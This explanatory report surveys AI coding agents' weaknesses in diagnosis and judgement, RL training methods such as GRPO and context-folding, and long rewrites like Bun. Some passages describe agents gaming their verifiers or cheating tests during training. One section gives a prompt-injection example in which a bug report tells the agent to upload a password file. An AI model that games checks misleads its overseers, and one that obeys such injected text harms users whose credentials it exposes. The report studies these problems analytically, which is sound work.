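Models that ran more experiments on average tended to diagnose better, but within each model, longer investigations did not help. Sessions with more experiments than that model's median succeeded 26% of the time, compared with 29% for those with fewer. The evidence was usually available, since the permitted experiments could identify the fault in 53 of the 60 networks.

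Only about 24% of the experiments the agents chose could separate the possible causes, compared with 19% for random choices. They still came across evidence that separated the causes in 91% of the relevant sessions, usually with many experiments left to run, but they identified the correct cause in only 30% of those sessions. In one session, three experiments in a row counted against a gene, and after 14 more the agent still blamed that gene.

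To find the step that failed, Gogleva and colleagues gave all seven models the same records of past investigations. When the models were also given two possible causes and the result each would produce in every experiment, they chose the correct cause 88–100% of the time. Without the predicted results, accuracy fell to 51–74%, compared with about 50% for guessing. The models could find and interpret the decisive result, but they had trouble working out what each cause would have produced.

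The models were also poor at recognising inconclusive results. When two causes predicted almost the same reading, most models usually picked the one whose prediction was closer to the measured value, even though the predictions differed by less than the measurement noise.

Successful agents had usually pushed the faulty gene or signal both up and down. Overall, agents diagnosed 71% of sessions correctly when they had pushed it both ways, compared with 4% when they had pushed it in only one direction. This doesn't prove that two-way testing caused the successes, because an agent that already suspected the right component would have had more reason to test it thoroughly.

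The tendency to repair without diagnosing clearly carries over to software, since *SREGym* found it in live services. The failure rates may not carry over, because Gogleva and colleagues don't claim that theirs apply even to real biology, and newer models may do better than the ones they tested.

Software also offers ways around the step that failed. An agent can read the code to see how its parts connect, which it couldn't do with the gene networks. If it still can't predict what a suspected fault would do, it can often put the fault into a test copy of the program and see whether the same symptoms appear. It's also often easy to undo a suspicious change and see if the failure stops, then restore the change and see if the failure returns.

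These methods depend on a copy that behaves like the real system. A copy of Google's index filled with ordinary documents would not have reproduced the problem. The team could instead have tested the live index by leaving out the few hundred heavily shared files and then putting them back, but it would have had to suspect those files first.

### Whether debugging requires general intelligence

In November 2023, Newman wrote that he wouldn't be surprised if complex debugging turned out to be "AGI-complete", meaning that only a system with general intelligence could do it well. He thought it may require a wide mix of exploration, logical reasoning and code analysis.

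Newman himself gave a good reason for caution a few months earlier, in Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox*. People once took chess as a sign of general intelligence, he recalled, because the only known chess players were people. Then programmers built decent chess programs that worked quite differently from a human mind. A task can seem to need general intelligence only because nobody has found another way to do it.

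Specialized programs have not won at debugging as they did at chess. In tests by Bi and colleagues, general-purpose models directing their own investigations beat programs and agents designed for diagnosis. These results support Newman's view that debugging draws on a broad mix of abilities. But they count against the strong form of his claim, because models that still fall short of people at open-ended research can find most isolated faults.

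Newman never defined "complex", so he could reply that those faults weren't complex. But if every fault that an agent solves stops counting as complex, no result can refute him. Faults that cross several layers of a system, or overlap with other faults, could reasonably count as complex, and agents did much worse on them in the tests from earlier in 2026.

Even there, the weakness may be narrower than a lack of general intelligence. Explaining the index overload required knowing both how databases work and how people use a picnic sign-up sheet, and language models have that kind of breadth from their training. In the gene networks, the models failed to work out the consequences of each possible cause. Developers can build exercises for that skill because a simulator can calculate the correct prediction for every fault and experiment.

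## Judgement: choosing well when feedback is slow or absent

Engineering judgement is the ability to choose well with incomplete information when the results will appear late or never. An engineer who finds the cause of a bug can usually prove it, but many engineering decisions never get such a clear answer.

An engineer who can quickly try two databases can choose between them by exploration, but needs judgement when trying both would take too long. Knowledge is not enough, because no engineer can look up which database a particular company's product should rely on for the next ten years. Test results are not enough either, since two databases can pass the same tests today and only one may still be in use in five years.

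### The choice of a storage system

Newman's main example is his team's choice of Bigtable over the Google Drive team's storage engine. He writes in Second Thoughts that one meeting covered 14 candidates, which the team narrowed to these two.

There was a good case for using the Drive engine. Docs and Drive would clearly have to work together some day, and the engine already had file-management functions that Newman's team would otherwise have to build on top of Bigtable. But the people who argued hardest for the engine had built it, and Google had been developing Drive for years without releasing anything.

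Many teams at Google used Bigtable, which some of the company's most respected engineers had developed. But those engineers had designed it for jobs like storing copies of web pages, not for documents that somebody was waiting to open, so its popularity was weaker evidence than it looked. The complaints about its speed were also weak evidence, because its developers had since fixed many of the problems.

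Each argument was unreliable in a different way, so counting the arguments on each side would not have helped. Newman had to consider when each person had last used a system, what they had used it for and what they stood to gain. The Drive engine's lack of revision histories was better evidence because it didn't depend on anyone's opinion.

In hindsight, Newman thinks Bigtable was clearly the right choice. Google never released that version of Drive, and the only product that used its engine shut down a few years later. The Drive that launched used a different system, built on Bigtable. But this evidence took years to emerge, and nobody ran Docs on the other engine. If Docs had used that engine, the Drive team might have finished it.

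### Why judgement is hard to measure and train

One good outcome is weak evidence of good judgement, because a coin toss would also have picked Bigtable half the time. Suppose an engineer makes the right choice between two options 70% of the time. An observer would need to see about 37 independent decisions to have an 80% chance of distinguishing this engineer from a coin at the usual 5% significance level, which would take about 37 years at one such decision a year.

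Researchers could give a model hundreds of past decisions at once, but they would know only how the option each company chose turned out. The model might also have already read about those outcomes. These problems are one reason why, as Understanding AI observes, most AI benchmarks use tasks that are well-defined, self-contained and easily verified.

Training also depends on feedback. In a coding exercise, a test suite can supply a reward within seconds. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

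Developers can ask experts to grade decisions instead of waiting for results, but experts disagree. If each expert recognises the better of two designs 60% of the time, a majority of five will be right 68% of the time, provided their mistakes are independent. Adding more experts won't help if they have all heard the same outdated stories about Bigtable.

An automatic measure of quality takes less effort, but a model may learn to satisfy the measure without serving its purpose. For example, it could meet a limit on function length by splitting a long function at an arbitrary line.

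### How code holds up when the requirements change

Another approach is to make the consequences arrive sooner. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 36 programming problems, each with three to eight stages, for a total of 196. At each stage, the agent receives a new specification and has to extend the program it wrote earlier. It starts each stage in a new session, with its old files but not the earlier conversation.

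One problem asks for a tool that searches source code. The first version has to handle only Python. Later stages add JavaScript and C++, then searches based on code structure, then automatic fixes, then three more languages. An agent that writes Python-specific rules throughout its first version will have to rewrite much of it at the second stage. The specification describes only what the program must do, so the agent has to choose the design. It never sees the tests.

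Besides running tests, Orlanski and colleagues measured two kinds of decline in the code. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. Structural erosion is the extent to which a program's complexity gathers in a few tangled functions. Each function *f* gets a mass:

mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

SLOC is the number of lines of code. CC, or cyclomatic complexity, is the number of independent paths through the function, so each additional "if" raises it. Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a CC above 10.

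Suppose a program has ten functions, each with 16 lines and a CC of 5. Each has a mass of 5 × √16 = 20, and erosion is zero. An agent then adds a new feature to one of them, which grows to 100 lines and a CC of 30. Its mass becomes 30 × √100 = 300, the total becomes 480, and erosion rises to 62.5%. If the agent had put the feature in several small functions, erosion would have stayed at zero.

None of the 15 models completed a whole problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of the stages and the core tests at 66.8%. Passing every test is a harsh standard, because an early mistake can cause failures at every later stage. The team had also discarded problems that leading agents could solve in a single attempt, which lowers every model's score.

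Erosion increased in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one problem, the main function in Claude Opus 4.7's code grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. The model handled seven command-line options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches and never wrote a shared function.

For comparison, the team measured 473 Python projects on GitHub and found that erosion increased in 53% of them. It also tried instructing the agents to avoid a list of bad habits.

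| Code | Erosion | Verbosity | Stages with every test passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agents, average | 0.68 | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, plain request | 0.64 | 0.46 | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, with the list | 0.42 | 0.31 | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4, plain request | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.7% |
| GPT-5.4, with the list | 0.28 | 0.24 | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5, plain request | 0.49 | 0.32 | 14.8% |
| GPT-5.5, with the list | 0.21 | 0.21 | 9.2% |
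| GitHub projects, average | 0.34 | 0.19 | Not applicable |

Orlanski and colleagues stress that better instructions improved the code at the start but generally didn't stop it from getting worse over the course of a problem, though GPT-5.4's code improved. But the table also shows that, with the list, GPT-5.5's code was less eroded than the average human project and nearly as concise, so the model could evidently write tidier code but didn't unless asked.

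However, tidier code did not pass more tests, and GPT-5.5 went from 29 fully correct stages to 18. So erosion may not be what makes agents fail over a handful of stages. It may do harm only after many more changes, or the measure may not capture what makes a design good, since a program can consist of short, simple functions and still be built on the wrong idea.

The study reports that erosion grows about five times faster in agents' code than in human code, but this comparison needs care as well. It measures agents' code after each added feature, and human code at commits sampled from a project's history, which may be far apart. The agents' programs were also new and small, so one bad function affects their scores more.

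The benchmark also doesn't test whether an agent can tell when a flexible design is unnecessary. Its programs always grow, which rewards an agent that prepares for growth. In real projects, the expected extension often never comes and the effort spent on a flexible design is wasted, so a good engineer has to guess whether it will come.

### Whether maintainers would accept the code

A project's maintainers have to keep working with its code, so their opinion is a reasonable substitute for the long-term result. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, asked maintainers whether they would merge agents' bug fixes into their projects. The Decoder reports that four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three widely used Python projects, reviewed 296 fixes written for SWE-bench Verified tasks.

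Maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the automatic tests. LeadDev gives a range of half to two-thirds, depending on the model. According to daily.dev, the share of fixes that maintainers would merge was on average 24 percentage points lower than the share that passed the tests.

Maintainers aren't perfectly consistent either, so METR also had them review fixes written by people and used the results as a baseline. If maintainers accepted only 70% of good human fixes, for instance, an agent whose fixes they accepted 35% of the time would get an adjusted score of 50%. The finding that maintainers would reject about half already includes this adjustment.

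The rejections are only partly about judgement. Some maintainers objected to the quality of the code, but many of the fixes The Decoder describes didn't solve the underlying problem or broke something else, which better tests would have caught. METR notes that the agents, which dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, couldn't respond to reviews as human contributors can, so it doesn't claim to have found a fundamental limit.

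The benchmark has since fallen out of favour. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) cites flawed tests and benchmark material in models' training data. The training data probably doesn't explain the rejections, since a model that remembered the official fix should have written something maintainers liked. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but five months later, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026), it estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken. Even where automatic checks exist, somebody has to judge whether they check the right thing.

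### METR's judgement tasks

METR tested judgement more directly in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's time-horizon measurements and added open-ended tasks related to AI research.

In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs. This takes something fairly close to engineering judgement, because the designer has to decide what is worth measuring, and a bad choice may show only after months of work on the test. Newsroom America, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful.

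It also says METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both statements can be true if the bar is lower than usefulness, perhaps set at a design an expert would take seriously but not adopt. In that case the models have improved considerably but still produce nothing METR would use. The ratings also depend on what one organisation's staff find useful.

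In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR seems to have used *Language Model Conceptual Argumentation*, a dataset on which METR (2026) had already tested Opus 5.5 in September. It contains 287 positions and 763 critiques of them written by people. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes one way to use it. The model reads a position and a critique, then rates the critique from 0 to 1 on seven qualities, and software compares the ratings with those of one human rater. If that person found the critique reasonably clear, the model's error is

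0.5|Δoverall| + 0.2|Δ(centrality × strength)| + 0.1|Δclarity| + 0.1|Δcorrectness| + 0.05|Δdead weight| + 0.05|Δsingle issue|

where Δ is the difference between the two ratings. Centrality is how close the critique comes to the heart of the position, and dead weight is material that contributes nothing. If the person gave a critique 0.4 overall, the model gave it 0.7 and they agreed on everything else, the error would be 0.15.

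This measures agreement with one careful reader. A model that understood an argument better than the reader would lose points for it. If METR scored people the same way, the result means models agreed with the reader less than other people did. That is still informative, because those people had no answer key either.

Scoring arguments uses only some of the skills Newman needed at Google. A reader of the dataset has everything relevant on the page, but Newman had to find out which facts were out of date before he could assess the Drive team's case.

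In its June evaluation of Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) saw the model choose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task and prioritize the wrong information. The same model had solved some software tasks that every public model METR had tested had failed.

### Colleagues, unclear requests and untrusted text

The remaining abilities on Newman's list also require judgement, mostly about people. Newman noted in 2023 that models could solve theory-of-mind puzzles, but only simple, generic ones. An agent can now learn something about its colleagues from version control, which records who last changed each line of code. It doesn't record whether that person understood the change or tends to oversell their own system, as some of Newman's informants did.

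An engineer also has to know when to ask what a request means. Asking is worthwhile if it takes less time than a wrong guess would waste, multiplied by the probability of guessing wrong. With a 10% chance of wasting five hours, the expected loss is 30 minutes, so a 15-minute conversation is worth having. To apply this rule, an agent needs a realistic estimate of how likely it is to have misunderstood. METR's June evaluation found that Mythos 5 still occasionally misread nuanced instructions in difficult tasks. Most coding benchmarks don't test whether an agent would ask, because they give it nobody to ask.

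Newman's concern about distinguishing instructions from other text has become more serious now that agents read web pages and bug reports. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in such text, for example by writing in a bug report that the reader must first upload the password file to a certain address to reproduce the fault. The harness can label where each text came from, but the model still has to decide how to treat it. The location alone isn't enough to decide, because an agent should follow the AGENTS.md file in its project but not a comment in a downloaded library.

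Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test. It also reports that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in some settings. Developers have made progress against prompt injection, but an agent with access to passwords still needs limits that don't depend on the model's judgement.

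### Whether the gap will last

Some researchers expect judgement to follow from larger models and wider training. Erdil and colleagues attributed models' narrowness to a lack of data and thought richer practice environments could fix it. Opus 5.5's better rating on designing evaluations fits this view, as does the finding that GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 wrote less eroded code than their predecessors. The effect of a simple list of bad habits suggests that models may already have better taste than they usually show.

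The opposing view is that AI will remain better at checkable work than at open-ended work. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between the two in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), although they expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers and companies have concentrated their training. METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks", but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

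Evidence from inside AI companies points the same way. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI has reported that its models do worse on its employees' real tasks than on METR's original tasks. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between such results and benchmark-based forecasts widened from June to October. But the employees' tasks were also harder, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of having no automatic check.

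The gap between coding ability and judgement can widen even while models' judgement improves rapidly and becomes good enough for most engineering decisions, as long as coding ability improves faster. To show that judgement won't follow from current training, the sceptics would need evidence that it has stopped improving, and the November results suggest that it hasn't.

Human engineers don't learn judgement from thousands of graded decisions either. Newman had chosen few storage systems for products like Google Docs, so his judgement must have come largely from other experience. Models have read about far more engineering decisions than any person has made, but those accounts tend to describe the chosen option and the reasons given afterwards. They seldom include the weeks of stale reports and partisan advice that came before. If judgement comes from practice at sorting through such material,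 models will need that practice at work or in training built to resemble it.

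## Training agents for long and exploratory work

Newman doubted that more of the same training would teach models to reason for days or debug difficult code, because almost nobody records the abandoned designs behind that kind of work. AI companies have tried to solve this by having models generate the missing experience, including abandoned designs, through their own attempts at tasks. Each attempt takes place in a training environment, a working copy of a project with tools for changing it, and a verifier scores the result.

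### Turning a past change into a task

Most training tasks for coding agents start from a pull request, a change that a programmer proposes and a project's maintainers accept or reject. Suppose an accepted pull request fixed a bug in how a program reads dates and added two tests for it. To make a training task, software restores the project to its state before the fix and installs its dependencies. The agent gets the original bug report but can't see the fix or the two tests. Those tests fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code, so they can serve as the verifier. The project's older tests check that the agent hasn't broken anything else.

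Getting old software to run is the slow part of building training tasks. In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) collected 64,689 candidate tasks from 358 Python projects, but about 200 hours of manual work made only 2,438 of them runnable, from 11 projects. They had stronger models attempt some of these tasks, then trained an open model with 32 billion weights to imitate 491 successful attempts. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 7.0% to 20.6%. Further training on its own successes didn't help in the harness they used.

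In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) avoided much of the work by installing one recent version of each project and planting new bugs in it. For example, a model might rewrite a function badly, or a simple program might delete a condition. They kept the roughly half of these bugs that made at least one passing test fail. This gave them 50,137 tasks from 128 projects for $1,360 and about 20 hours of one person's time. The median bug involved only five lines of code, so these tasks give practice in finding bugs but very little in choosing a design.

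By 2026, agents could do most of the installation. In the *SWE-rebench V2* pipeline (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich et al., 2026), an agent tries to install a project, reads the errors and revises its script until the tests run. Software then runs the whole test suite with and without the original fix, and discards tasks whose results vary between repeated runs. Three models also check whether the bug report contains enough information, and all three must agree. This left 32,079 tasks in 20 programming languages, out of about 580,000 candidates. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) applies a similar process to a million pull requests and has an agent write tests where the developers left none, so any mistake in those tests carries over into the reward.

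So verifiable tasks are no longer scarce, but Newman was asking about work that takes days or weeks. Few projects of that length are submitted as a single pull request with tests that cover all the work.

### Learning from a group of attempts

A model that learns by imitation needs something better to imitate. Reinforcement learning needs only a verifier. In GRPO, the most common group-based method, the model attempts the same task *n* times, and the verifier gives each rollout *i* a reward *rᵢ*. The algorithm then calculates how far each rollout did better or worse than the group, a number called its advantage:

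Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

Here r̄ is the group's average reward and σ is the standard deviation of its rewards. The algorithm moves the model's weights in the direction

Σᵢ Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

where π(yᵢ | x) is the probability that the model produces rollout *yᵢ* when given task *x*. A positive advantage makes everything the model wrote in that rollout more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

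Suppose an agent attempts the date bug four times and only the first attempt passes the tests. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The first attempt gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. If the agent reproduced the bug before editing only in the first attempt, the model becomes a little more likely to do the same with the next bug. If all four attempts had passed, or all four had failed, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group.

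Dividing by the standard deviation can exaggerate trivial differences. If all four attempts pass, but one loses 0.01 for untidy code, its advantage is −1.73, the same as if it had failed completely, and the others each get 0.58. Cursor left out the division for this reason when training its coding model, according to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026).

### When most attempts fail

A model that succeeds at a task once in a thousand attempts will rarely learn from it. The chance that a group of 16 rollouts contains at least one success is

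1 − 0.999¹⁶ ≈ 1.6%

so more than 98% of groups teach nothing. Researchers call this the problem of sparse reward. At a success rate of 10%, about 81% of groups would contain a success.

Long tasks make the problem much more expensive. Kirgis and colleagues gave an agent $3,000 to spend on the model for each research question. At that price, a group of 16 rollouts would cost $48,000. If one rollout in a thousand succeeded, a developer would spend about $3 million on average to get one group containing a success. A developer pays less than its customers to run its own model, but would still need many such groups.

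One remedy is a curriculum, which starts with tasks the model sometimes solves and moves to harder ones as it improves. Cursor used harder tasks more often in the later stages of training. Tasks the model never solves require outside help, such as a teacher's solutions. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) sorted mathematics problems by how many attempts a model needed, up to 256. They picked 20 problems near or just beyond the limit of what it could solve, trained it on a teacher's solutions to them, and then used ordinary reinforcement learning. They did this three times, remeasuring the model's limit each time. The share of test problems that a model solved at least once in 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points on average, compared with a fall of 0.5 points under reinforcement learning alone.

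Another remedy is partial credit. If four failed attempts pass 6, 2, 2 and 0 of ten tests, a reward for each test passed lets the algorithm compare them. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) found that frequent and correct rewards can even teach a model behaviour it almost never showed before. But correct rewards are hard to make for design problems. Newman's first program for Writely found the right text every time but was far too slow. A reward for correct output would have favoured it over a fast program with a small error, even though the fast program might have been closer to a design he could use.

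### Which actions deserve the credit

A rollout may include hundreds of tool calls and tens of thousands of tokens, but the verifier gives it a single reward. GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token the model wrote. Suppose an agent finds the true cause of a bug at step 30, then breaks an unrelated function at step 180. The tests fail, so training discourages the correct diagnosis along with the mistake. Deciding which actions caused the result is called credit assignment.

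With enough rollouts, good actions appear more often in successes than in failures and the errors average out, but the number needed can be very large. If reproducing a bug before editing raises the success rate from 50% to 55%, reliably distinguishing that benefit from luck would take about 1,600 rollouts with the action and 1,600 without it.

An alternative is to score each step as well as the final result, either by calculation or with a trained judge. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested several ways to do this in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*. In FrozenLake, a small grid game, software can calculate the exact value of every move, and rewards based on those values helped the model succeed even when it had few moves. In BFCL, a test of tool use, step values can't be calculated this way, and methods that estimated them did no better than ordinary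 group rewards when the agent had few turns.

Engineering is much more like the tool-use test. To score an agent's decision to abandon a design, a judge would have to know whether the design could have worked, which requires much of the ability that the training is supposed to produce.

### Whether training creates new abilities

Reinforcement learning can reinforce only what a model has produced, so some researchers argue that it makes solutions the model can already produce more likely without adding new ones. They test this by giving the model as it was before this training many attempts at a problem, because a solution it could already produce should eventually appear.

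Suppose a model solves each of two problems in 2% of attempts. After training, it solves one of them in 60% of attempts and never solves the other. Its average success rate per attempt has risen from 2% to 30%. But given 256 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only one.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual problems. Trained models did better on a single attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion weights scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. A model with that many attempts might guess a numerical answer by luck, so the team read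 a sample of the solutions and found that most of the hardest problems had at least one with valid reasoning. Lucky guesses are less of a concern in programming, where a guess is unlikely to pass a full set of tests.

ProRL, another project from 2025, reached the opposite conclusion. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), ProRL reported that longer training could bring out behaviour that the original model did not show even after extensive sampling. The project used more training steps and a wide variety of tasks, and periodically reset the reference model, the earlier version that training keeps the new one close to.

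Ordinary training still sometimes fails to help a model solve new problems. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a report on practical training experience, the original model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts and the trained model solved 19. The trained model solved none of the ten problems that the original had missed. The team cancelled a planned longer run, so it never tested ProRL's recipe.

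Yue and colleagues suggested that training might add more if models interacted with an environment over many turns. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* with a small model trained to answer questions by searching. Some questions needed two linked searches, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 linked questions, the trained model solved 81 and the original solved 77. The two models differed on six questions, five of which the trained model solved. This is weak evidence of an improvement, because a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time.

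The comparison with imitation is more convincing. A model that learned to copy expert searches on the same training questions solved only 73. Ten questions were solved by either this model or the one trained by reinforcement learning, but not both, and the reinforcement learning model solved nine of them. It seems to have learned something from practice that it would not have learned by copying experts.

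Zhu and colleagues found that agents trained over many turns stayed ahead of the original models on four interactive tests as the number of attempts grew. When they put both models in the same situation partway through a programming task, the trained model's next step was better in only 46.8% of cases. When they inserted a mistake first, its next step was better in 67.3% of cases, and it went on to finish the task 38.5% of the time, compared with 22.9% for the original. The trained agents had mainly become better at recovering from errors. Recovery uses up turns, and the agents' advantage shrank or disappeared when they had few turns.

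This matters for exploration because an engineer has to notice when something has gone wrong and change course. But recovering from one bad edit is much easier than giving up a design after five days, and the models in this experiment were small. Cursor's results come from a far larger model and more realistic work. During Composer 2's reinforcement learning, its average score on coding tasks and its best score from several attempts both rose.

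In long tasks, it also matters less whether training gives a model a new ability or makes a solution more likely. Suppose a task needs 200 suitable actions in a row, and the original model takes each one 90% of the time. It will complete the sequence about once in 1.4 billion attempts. If training raises 90% to 99%, the model will succeed 13% of the time. The original model could already take every action, but sampling from it would not have produced the complete solution in a practical number of attempts. The contrast is less extreme for real agents because they can correct some mistakes.

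Reinforcement learning can fail when the model never puts the right ideas together. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, trained three small models on artificial tasks that combined simple skills. Some versions could carry out every skill reliably but failed to learn the combination because they never produced a complete solution during training. A modest number of worked examples was enough for reinforcement learning to start working. Similarly, GPT-4 found all the ideas for Newman's document problem but never combined them. More practice on that problem would have taught it nothing unless it produced the combination at least occasionally or received partial credit.

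The order of training may also affect whether reinforcement learning extends what a model can do. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning widened the range of problems a model could solve when researchers applied it directly to an unfinished model. When the model had first been trained on solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning mostly made it more consistent. The 2026 results contradict the general claim that reinforcement learning can't extend what a model can do. They support the narrower claim that it needs some success, or a good way to measure partial success, to build on.

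### Training a model to manage its own memory

The same method can teach an agent what to keep in its context window. *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025) introduced context-folding, which gives the agent two extra tools. The "branch" tool starts a smaller job, such as finding the code responsible for a bug. When the agent finishes the job, it calls "return" with a short message. The harness then removes the branch's steps from the context window and keeps only the message. A branch resembles a subagent, except that it starts with the main agent's history and the model learns through practice when to branch.

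The agent learned this badly when it was rewarded only for the final result. The share of coding runs that finished within the limit fell from 78.1% to 61.2%, which illustrates the credit assignment problem. Sun and colleagues then added penalties for particular steps. The agent lost reward for doing lengthy work in the main history once that history was more than half full, for failed tool calls, and for straying from a branch's assigned job, as judged by a small model. With these penalties, 96.2% of the runs finished. A learned judge could help here because it had to answer only a narrow question.

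The table compares agents built on the same 36-billion-weight model, all after reinforcement learning. BrowseComp-Plus consists of research questions that require many searches.

| Agent | Context window in tokens | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything, short window | 32,768 | 44.6% | 48.0% |
| Keeps everything, long window | 327,680 | 54.0% | 57.4% |
| Summarises when the window fills | 32,768 | 52.7% | 55.0% |
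| Folds, reward for the result only | 32,768 | 56.7% | 56.4% |
| Folds, with the added penalties | 32,768 | 62.0% | 58.0% |

Folding clearly beat a context window ten times as large on research questions. On bug fixes, the two differed by only three tasks out of 500, so folding performed about as well with a much smaller window. The agent also handled longer tasks than it had trained on. It had trained with at most ten branches, but used an average of 32.6 when Sun and colleagues combined 50 questions into one.

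Cursor trains its model to write its own summaries, as Cassano and Rush explain in *Training Composer for longer horizons*. One training rollout can contain several rounds of compaction. The final reward applies to everything the model wrote, including the summaries, so training favours summaries that led to success. On Cursor's own benchmark, this training halved the errors caused by compaction compared with a carefully written summarisation prompt. The trained model's summaries averaged about 1,000 tokens, while those produced with the prompt averaged more than 5,000.

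In one test, an early version of Composer spent 170 turns getting the video game Doom to run on a simulated processor. It summarized more than 100,000 tokens of work in about 1,000. The summary recorded why a standard build would not work on that processor, which changes had fixed earlier crashes, and that the program still stopped before drawing a picture.

Training a model this way can be unstable. *FoldAct* (Shao, Miao and colleagues, 2025) points out that a summary determines what the model sees next, so as the model learns to write different summaries, it also has to make its later decisions from different information. *SuffiCE* (2026) still describes methods for learning to summarise as immature, saying that training is hard to get started and results are poor on unfamiliar tasks. The difficulty in getting started is probably another case of sparse reward, because an agent that writes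 bad summaries seldom completes a long task. Developers may not need to train the main model. *SUMONE* (2026) trains a small separate model to summarise other agents' work. Its summaries worked better than the agents' own on SWE-bench Verified and cost less.

These methods improve working memory during a task, but they do not train persistent memory. The reward comes when the task ends, so the agent gets no reward for writing notes that would only help later. A developer could link several tasks from one project and reward early notes when later tasks succeed. But each rollout would then be much longer, making rewards sparser and credit harder to assign.

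### Richer environments

Erdil and colleagues, whose company Mechanize sells training environments, think that better environments can overcome most of these limits. In 2025 they compared training in existing environments to learning software engineering without internet access, virtual machines to test programs on, or the chance to work with more than two people at once. They proposed first training models on records of professionals at work, so that the models would succeed often enough to learn from reinforcement learning in environments that capture more of the job. If these environments are varied enough, they expect models to learn how to learn from their successes and failures in real work, without anyone building an environment for each new job.

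Cursor has moved some way in this direction by training Composer in the same harness its customers use, on tasks meant to resemble real requests. Its benchmark comes from its own engineers' sessions, and the median task changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in SWE-bench Verified and a related benchmark. The requests are short and often vague. In one, an engineer reports that a program announced a failure even though its second and third attempts succeeded. The agent has to ignore misleading warnings in the logs and trace the fault to a tool that mistranslated the code. Composer 2 scored 61.3% on this benchmark, well above earlier versions. This is evidence that realistic practice helps with hard debugging, although an engineer's session is still far shorter than Newman's week-long project.

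There is less evidence that practice in one kind of environment improves work in others. Of the four measures in Epoch AI's study of AI progress, only WeirdML showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model five chances to submit working code and no outside tools, and training has not focused on this kind of task. Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier WeirdML data, so it could have missed an acceleration. But if the difference is real, models have improved mainly at what they practised, and developers would have to build environments for a very large part of the job.

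A more basic objection is that training rewards only what the verifier checks. During Composer's training, the model began leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments and at one point stopped using any tool except the command line. An agent can do both and still pass the tests. Cursor watched for such behaviour and added rewards for coding style, communication and sensible use of tools. This works for faults that people notice and can describe. Agents can also learn to pass the tests by cheating, and a richer environment does not prevent this by itself.

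A reward for a good choice of database is hard to write. But if a developer trained a model on sequences like those in Orlanski and colleagues' test of changing requirements, and based the reward on the whole sequence, early design choices would affect the reward without anyone grading them. The training algorithm would then have to attribute a failure in the last session to a decision in the first.

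## How far agents get on long projects, and where they fail

The largest projects agents have finished so far are rewrites, in which they translate a working program from one programming language into another. The developer who ran one of these said it would have taken three engineers about a year by hand. Agents do much worse when they have to extend their own code through a long series of new requests.

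### Rewriting existing programs

Bun is a program that runs, tests and packages JavaScript code, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Its developers wrote it in Zig, a language that leaves much of memory management to the programmer, and kept having to fix crashes and memory leaks. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated its 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust, whose compiler catches many memory errors. The work took 11 days in May 2026, with up to 64 copies of Claude running at once, mostly a pre-release version of Fable 5. It would have cost about $165,000 at public prices. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

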